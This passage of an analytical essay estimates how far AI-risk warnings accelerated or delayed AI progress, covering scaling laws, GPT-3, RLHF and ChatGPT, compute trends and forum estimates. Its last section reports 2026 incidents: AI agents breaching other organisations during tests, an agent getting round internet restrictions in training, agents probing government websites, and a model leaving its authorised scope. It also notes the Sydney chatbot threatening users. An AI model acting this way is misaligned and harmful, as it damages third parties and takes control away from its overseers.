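Here m is the amount of data, α is a constant that depends on the problem, and β is a negative number that sets how quickly the error falls. Theorists had mostly predicted a β of −0.5 or −1, but the measured values were usually between −0.07 and −0.35. At −0.07, doubling the data removes about 5 per cent of the error, and at −0.35 it removes about 22 per cent. Better model designs reduced the error but didn't make it fall faster as the data grew.

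Baidu studied scaling for commercial reasons. Its researchers, Hestness and colleagues, complained that better designs often depend on "unreliable epiphany", and presented more data and computation as a lower-risk way to improve products. Their experiments used roughly 50 years of processor time, spread over many machines, so at least one company was willing to pay for scaling research without being motivated by fear of AI.

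Even Baidu's work had some connection to the people who worried about AI. Hestness and colleagues cite a speech-recognition paper as an earlier sign of the same pattern, and its first author was Dario Amodei. He worked at Baidu before he joined OpenAI, and by then he was already worried about superintelligence. But Baidu wanted a speech recogniser for its products and would have hired somebody else to build one.

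### Scaling laws

In January 2020, a mostly OpenAI team published the results that people now usually mean by "scaling laws". Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured a language model's *loss*, which is a score for how badly it predicts text. The loss fell along separate power laws as they increased the size of the model, the amount of data and the computation used for training. Some of the trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. For computation used as efficiently as possible, the law was:

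loss ∝ computation^(−0.050)

Ten times as much computation therefore lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. The team also calculated that a developer with ten times as much computation should make the model about 5.4 times larger but use only about 1.9 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this advice with leading to very large models such as GPT-3.

Other researchers were close behind or, on some points, ahead. Baidu had published its power laws for data two years earlier. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) used them to project the data and model size needed to reach a chosen accuracy, and found that language would need the most data. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), which draws on earlier published work, fits one formula to the joint effect of model size and data in vision and language. Given this work, someone else would probably have published a law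 for computation within a year or two.

A replacement might have given different advice, though. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found that the best model grows more slowly than the data, while Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended growing the model faster than the data. Baidu, however, was looking for the model that best fits a given set of data, and OpenAI for the best use of a fixed amount of computation. In 2022 DeepMind researchers concluded that model and data should grow at about the same rate, which means that OpenAI's advice had made models larger than they needed to be. A company that relied on Baidu's results could have trained a smaller model on more text and done at least as well. OpenAI's exact formula was therefore less important than its confidence that more computation would produce better models.

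Anyone could have drawn that confidence from Baidu's scaling-law paper after December 2017. Yet nobody, including Baidu, trained a language model on the scale of GPT-3 in the next two and a half years. This suggests that publishing a scaling law was not enough to make companies spend the money. The evidence is not strong, because Baidu had mostly tested designs older than the transformer, and a reader could reasonably have doubted that the curves would continue so far.

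### The bet on GPT-3

Language models were already growing quickly before GPT-3. The usual measure of size is the number of *parameters*, the adjustable values that training sets.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | August 2019 | 8.3 billion |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion |
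| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |

From GPT-2 to Turing-NLG, the largest model grew about elevenfold in a year. At that rate, a model of GPT-3's size would have appeared around the end of January 2021, eight months after GPT-3 itself. This crude figure is close to Ben Cottier's more careful estimate of 11 months.

The baseline trend already reflects OpenAI's work, because it begins with a model that OpenAI made. Nvidia built its model on GPT-2's design, and Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019. Without OpenAI, the companies in the table might have started later or enlarged their models more slowly. Eight months is therefore an estimate of the time saved by the decision to build GPT-3, and it excludes any time OpenAI had already saved by speeding up its competitors.

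The decision seems to have depended on Amodei more than on most of his colleagues. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, by the blogger henryaj, quotes the journalist Karen Hao's account. In her account, Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand Nvidia processors, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for one language model. Many OpenAI researchers doubted that it would work, and some preferred to enlarge the models gradually. Amodei insisted, and other leaders supported him.

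It is harder to tell whether AI-risk warnings made Amodei insist. According to henryaj, he saw larger language models as the fastest route to AGI, so the warnings can explain his choice only if he also thought careful people should reach AGI first. A simpler explanation is that he had already seen speech recognition improve with more data at Baidu. OpenAI's internal proposals for using the supercomputer would help settle this, particularly if they show whether colleagues less worried about AI wanted a model of the same size.

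Google could have paid for a language model ten times larger than anyone else's. It designed its own AI chips and had far more money than OpenAI, but its researchers had not made the case for such a model. The gradual approach that Amodei's colleagues preferred would also have reached that size eventually. If there is an even chance that, without the warnings, nobody at OpenAI would have pushed for GPT-3 when Amodei did, and if his push saved 11 months, then the warnings saved an expected five or six months through this decision.

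### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

GPT-3 could continue a piece of text but was not reliably helpful. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) helped change that. People compare two of a model's answers and choose the better one. A second network learns from many such choices to predict which answers people prefer. Developers then adjust the language model until the second network gives its answers high scores.

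This was safety research rather than a warning, but people who believed the warnings did much of it. henryaj credits Amodei and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher at OpenAI, with inventing the method. That gives them slightly too much credit, since Bradley Knox and Peter Stone trained software agents from human ratings in 2008. Christiano proposed the approach in 2015 and published an influential version with colleagues from OpenAI and DeepMind in 2017. He hoped to have it working on language models in the first half of 2018, but the first such project took until 2019.

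Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defends this work and estimates how much it sped up AI. He guesses that he was among the 100 people who most accelerated AI between 2017 and 2020, but not among the top ten. He thinks he sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is about four days. He also thinks RLHF would have been developed anyway once it mattered commercially, and that training a model to imitate good answers written by people works nearly as well.

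Habryka disagreed in the comments, arguing that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI launched in November 2022, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as $10 billion of extra investment. He also pointed out that nobody else had used RLHF in the year and a half between the two. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

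He made an exception for Anthropic, because many of its staff came from OpenAI. He could also have made one for DeepMind, which presented Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022. But Geoffrey Irving, one of Sparrow's senior researchers, had led RLHF work at OpenAI before moving to DeepMind. So all three laboratories known to be using RLHF for chatbots in late 2022 had learned it partly from the same few people. This doesn't show that others couldn't have developed it, but it removes the best evidence that they were about to.

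Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use, behaved like an assistant and surprised people who had not noticed how good language models had become. He argued that GPT-4 or something else would soon have surprised them anyway. He also expected that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have made something equally good without the earlier safety work. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too, so he was not an example of a developer who had never heard the warnings.

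Comparing Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in February 2023, with a chatbot trained using RLHF does not isolate the effect of RLHF, because too much else differed between them. The Bing chatbot called itself Sydney and sometimes insulted or threatened users. According to an outside guess reported in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that the best alternative to RLHF did not produce a sellable product. Others replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since older models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as Sydney did. Sydney could also search the web, where users were deliberately posting text to provoke it.

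Habryka and Christiano's argument narrowed their disagreement. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, counting very broadly, so his $10 billion figure was only 2 to 5 per cent of it. Christiano then estimated that releasing ChatGPT, a demonstration of the technology as Hiroshima was, had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Even Habryka, who considered the release very harmful, estimated 8 to 16 weeks. His estimate was higher because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending and might have set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks.

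### Looking for a break in training computation

If the new laboratories greatly sped up AI, the computation used to train models might have started growing faster after their founding. Epoch AI, a research group, found in 2022 that training computation had doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. DeepMind was founded in 2010, but it then had only a few staff and no large models, so researchers' switch to graphics processors and the success of deep learning are much better explanations for the faster growth.

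Epoch also found that a group of unusually large models began to appear in late 2015, using 10 to 100 times as much computation as typical ones. OpenAI launched that December but had not trained anything yet. The first model in the group was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and Google's translation system followed in 2016. If DeepMind could not have started without investors who feared AI, the warnings may have indirectly led to these larger models. But Google owned DeepMind by then and paid for the machines, so the models also had a commercial cause.

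Epoch later found that the computation used to train the largest language models grew faster before GPT-3 than after it. It grew by as much as nine times a year between 2017 and GPT-3, then by about four or five times a year, the usual rate for leading AI models of all kinds. Language models were catching up with the rest of the field before 2020, and had caught up by the time of GPT-3.

Even a sharp break in the trend in 2020 would not have shown that the warnings caused it, because the transformer, Microsoft's investment and better chips all arrived within a few years of each other. The smooth trend does not rule out an effect either, because the warnings began before deep learning took off and their influence could already be part of the trend. No comparable data exist for a world without the warnings.

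Progress also depends on better methods, which achieve more with the same amount of computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the gains it could explain between 2012 and 2023 to replacing recurrent networks with transformers, and finds that this advantage grows with scale. The largest single improvement therefore came from Google's translation research, which belongs to the baseline. But much of the value of transformers appeared only when somebody trained very large ones, and OpenAI did that early.

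### What people on LessWrong estimated

In 2023, readers of *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* discussed how many years Habryka had meant by "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". The discussion took place on LessWrong, the forum where much of the AI-risk community writes, and produced four figures, which are estimates of different things.

| Figure | Whose it was | What it described |
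|---|---|---|
| Less than 4 years | A commenter questioning Habryka | The delay to AGI, even if the community had given the field a ten-year head start |
| About 5 years | A second commenter | The expected speed-up |
| 3 per cent | Habryka, in reply | The chance that the speed-up was more than a decade |
| 10 to 40 years | A commenter who had helped to revive LessWrong | What this person thought other people believed |

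Only the first figure came with a detailed argument. The commenter accepted that companies such as DeepMind might have made it respectable to spend millions of dollars on general AI, but argued that video games and other industries would still have paid for better chips. As computation became cheaper, more people could have tried training large models, and the commenter, who had done fringe AI work for fun, expected to have been one of them. Late starters could have moved very fast, because most progress seemed to come from trying many things on better hardware rather than from ideas that people had to discover in order.

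The commenter who gave five years was angry about the speed-up but did not explain the figure. The range of 10 to 40 years is the weakest of the four, because its author was expressing surprise that others thought the answer was "only" five. Habryka, who made the original accusation, called an expected speed-up of a decade "quite extreme", and so rejected most of that range. Another participant expected hardware to become cheap enough within a decade for somebody to try today's methods. Somebody else listed researchers who would have worked on AI without LessWrong, including Sutskever, Hinton, LeCun and Hassabis.

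### Why the estimates differ

The catch-up formula used earlier for the chemist's weapon also applies here. If a ten-year head start leaves a gap of less than four years, late starters must recover more than 60 per cent of the delay. If they recovered exactly 60 per cent, a ten-year speed-up would require starting 25 years earlier. Without the warnings, nobody would then have begun a serious attempt at general AI until 2035, 25 years after DeepMind was founded. That is hard to believe, because Google, Facebook and Baidu were all enlarging their networks by 2015.

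The rate of catch-up depends on what continues to improve without the worried laboratories. Suppose a milestone needs a training run that costs ten times as much as any company without AI-risk motives would pay at that date. Epoch has estimated that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years, and that better methods halve the computation needed for a given result about every eight months. Suppose also that companies' budgets double every year. A tenfold gap takes about 3.3 doublings to close, so:

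wait = 3.3 / doublings per year

| What keeps improving | Doublings per year | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.4 | 8.3 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 1.4 | 2.4 years |
| Hardware, budgets and methods | 2.9 | 1.1 years |

The answer is therefore many years if we imagine companies waiting for cheaper chips, but about one year if we imagine an otherwise normal AI industry. The last row is too optimistic, because the laboratories helped improve the methods and their success encouraged others to raise their budgets. If budgets doubled only every two years and methods improved at half the rate, the wait would be two years. The chips aren't completely independent either, since Nvidia now designs them largely for AI, but in this version slowing hardware progress to one doubling every three and a half years adds only about two months.

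The tenfold gap is an assumption, suggested by the difference in size between GPT-3 and Microsoft's model. The calculation also covers only one milestone. GPT-3 could have come two years early without bringing AGI forward by two years, because later models also depended on how quickly chips, power stations and data centres could be built. For the milestones reached so far, a gross effect of a few months to two or three years seems most plausible. Five years is possible if the warnings were needed to make general AI respectable and budgets would have stayed low without them, but a decade would require nearly all other progress to have stopped.

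### Two essays about the missing history

One piece of speculative fiction describes a "quiet" route to AGI in a world without AI-risk warnings. In the story, Yudkowsky never influenced anyone, Hinton never worried about AI, and nobody founded DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. AlexNet and the transformer still appear, but cloud companies treat language models as dull office software. The public learns about them in the spring of 2025, about two and a half years after ChatGPT was released in our world. By 2027 companies are spending billions of dollars on training with better chips and have almost caught up with us.

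The author says that none of this is evidence and offers it as a reply to the equally fictional assumption that a world without the warnings would simply be slower. That is fair, and the story usefully illustrates a long start shift with a short finish shift. But it breaks several of the rules for a good counterfactual. Hinton became worried late, partly because he saw how good the models had become, so removing his worries changes far more than removing Yudkowsky's essays.

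An event unrelated to the absence of AI-risk warnings also speeds the story's catch-up. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In the story, supply problems and European regulators lead it to license its technology to several other firms during the pandemic, so chip production can later expand quickly. If ASML had kept its monopoly, the late starters would probably have caught up more slowly.

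henryaj's essay argues for the opposite conclusion. In his account, people in the effective altruism movement discovered the scaling laws, invented RLHF and pushed for larger models, and so helped to build what they feared. He admits that the counterfactual is unknown and that all this might have happened anyway. His best evidence is Hao's description of the doubts inside OpenAI, which suggests that a model as large as GPT-3 was not the obvious next step even for experts with a new supercomputer.

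His case is weaker where he calls the contributions essential. He writes that without scaling laws nobody would have been willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, but Baidu had found similar laws for commercial reasons. He doubts that anyone else wanted to spend millions on language models, though Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were all training larger ones by early 2020. He also leaves out the contributions of people with other motives. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* noted that ordinary language researchers at Google had introduced the transformer, and that Alec Radford's work at OpenAI on training it to predict text had "no relationship to alignment".

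henryaj compares the AI researchers with Szilard, who tried secrecy before he turned to the American government, and suggests that they should have stayed with secrecy for longer. Secrecy at OpenAI would not have hidden what Baidu had already published, but it might have delayed the effect of GPT-3 on competitors, which Cottier puts at six months for DeepMind and Google.

### Delays and the pauses of 2026

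The warnings also caused some delay, which must be subtracted from the gross effect. They helped to create both Anthropic and OpenAI, and henryaj notes that Anthropic had a private preview of its chatbot Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic has said that it held Claude back partly to avoid setting off a race. If it had released Claude in the summer of 2022, the public might have discovered chatbots a few months earlier.

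Christiano argues that such delays are partly temporary, because if developers avoid making AI useful, investors underestimate it for a while, then spend faster once they realise their mistake. The same kind of catch-up reduces the gross speed-up from the warnings, so it would be inconsistent to assume strong catch-up when estimating the speed-up and none when estimating the delay.

The clearest delays came in 2026, after AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computers. henryaj mentions an attack that July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI soon found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it also delayed its largest planned run of that kind of training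 until 28 August.

Anthropic had found that its models breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It described pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August. OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models in September. The Press Trust of India attributed this pause to an agent that had got round internet restrictions during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

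The incidents were probably enough to cause some kind of pause. Any company whose software attacked other businesses would have to worry about lawsuits, regulators and customers, even if nobody had written about superintelligence. Meta is a partial comparison, because Mark Zuckerberg once called Musk's fears about AI hysterical. ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns. But by 2026 everyone in the industry had heard the warnings, so Meta's delay can't show what a company would do without them.

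The warnings may have affected how the companies understood the incidents and how long they stopped. Two research groups with roots in the AI-risk community, METR and Redwood Research, published investigations of the Hugging Face attack. A company could see an agent that breaks out of a test as an ordinary security fault that can be fixed over a weekend, or as the loss of control that AI-risk writers had predicted. The second interpretation gives it more reason to stop training as well as repair its security. Internal messages from July and August would be the best evidence, especially if they show engineers proposing a short repair and safety staff asking for a longer pause.

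A two-week pause in one kind of training delays the finished model by two weeks only if that training determined when the model would be finished. Staff could have prepared data or tested other parts of the system during the pause. Even if the August pauses caused delays of their full length, they would offset only a small part of an acceleration of a year or more. The September pause could matter more because OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had better safeguards.
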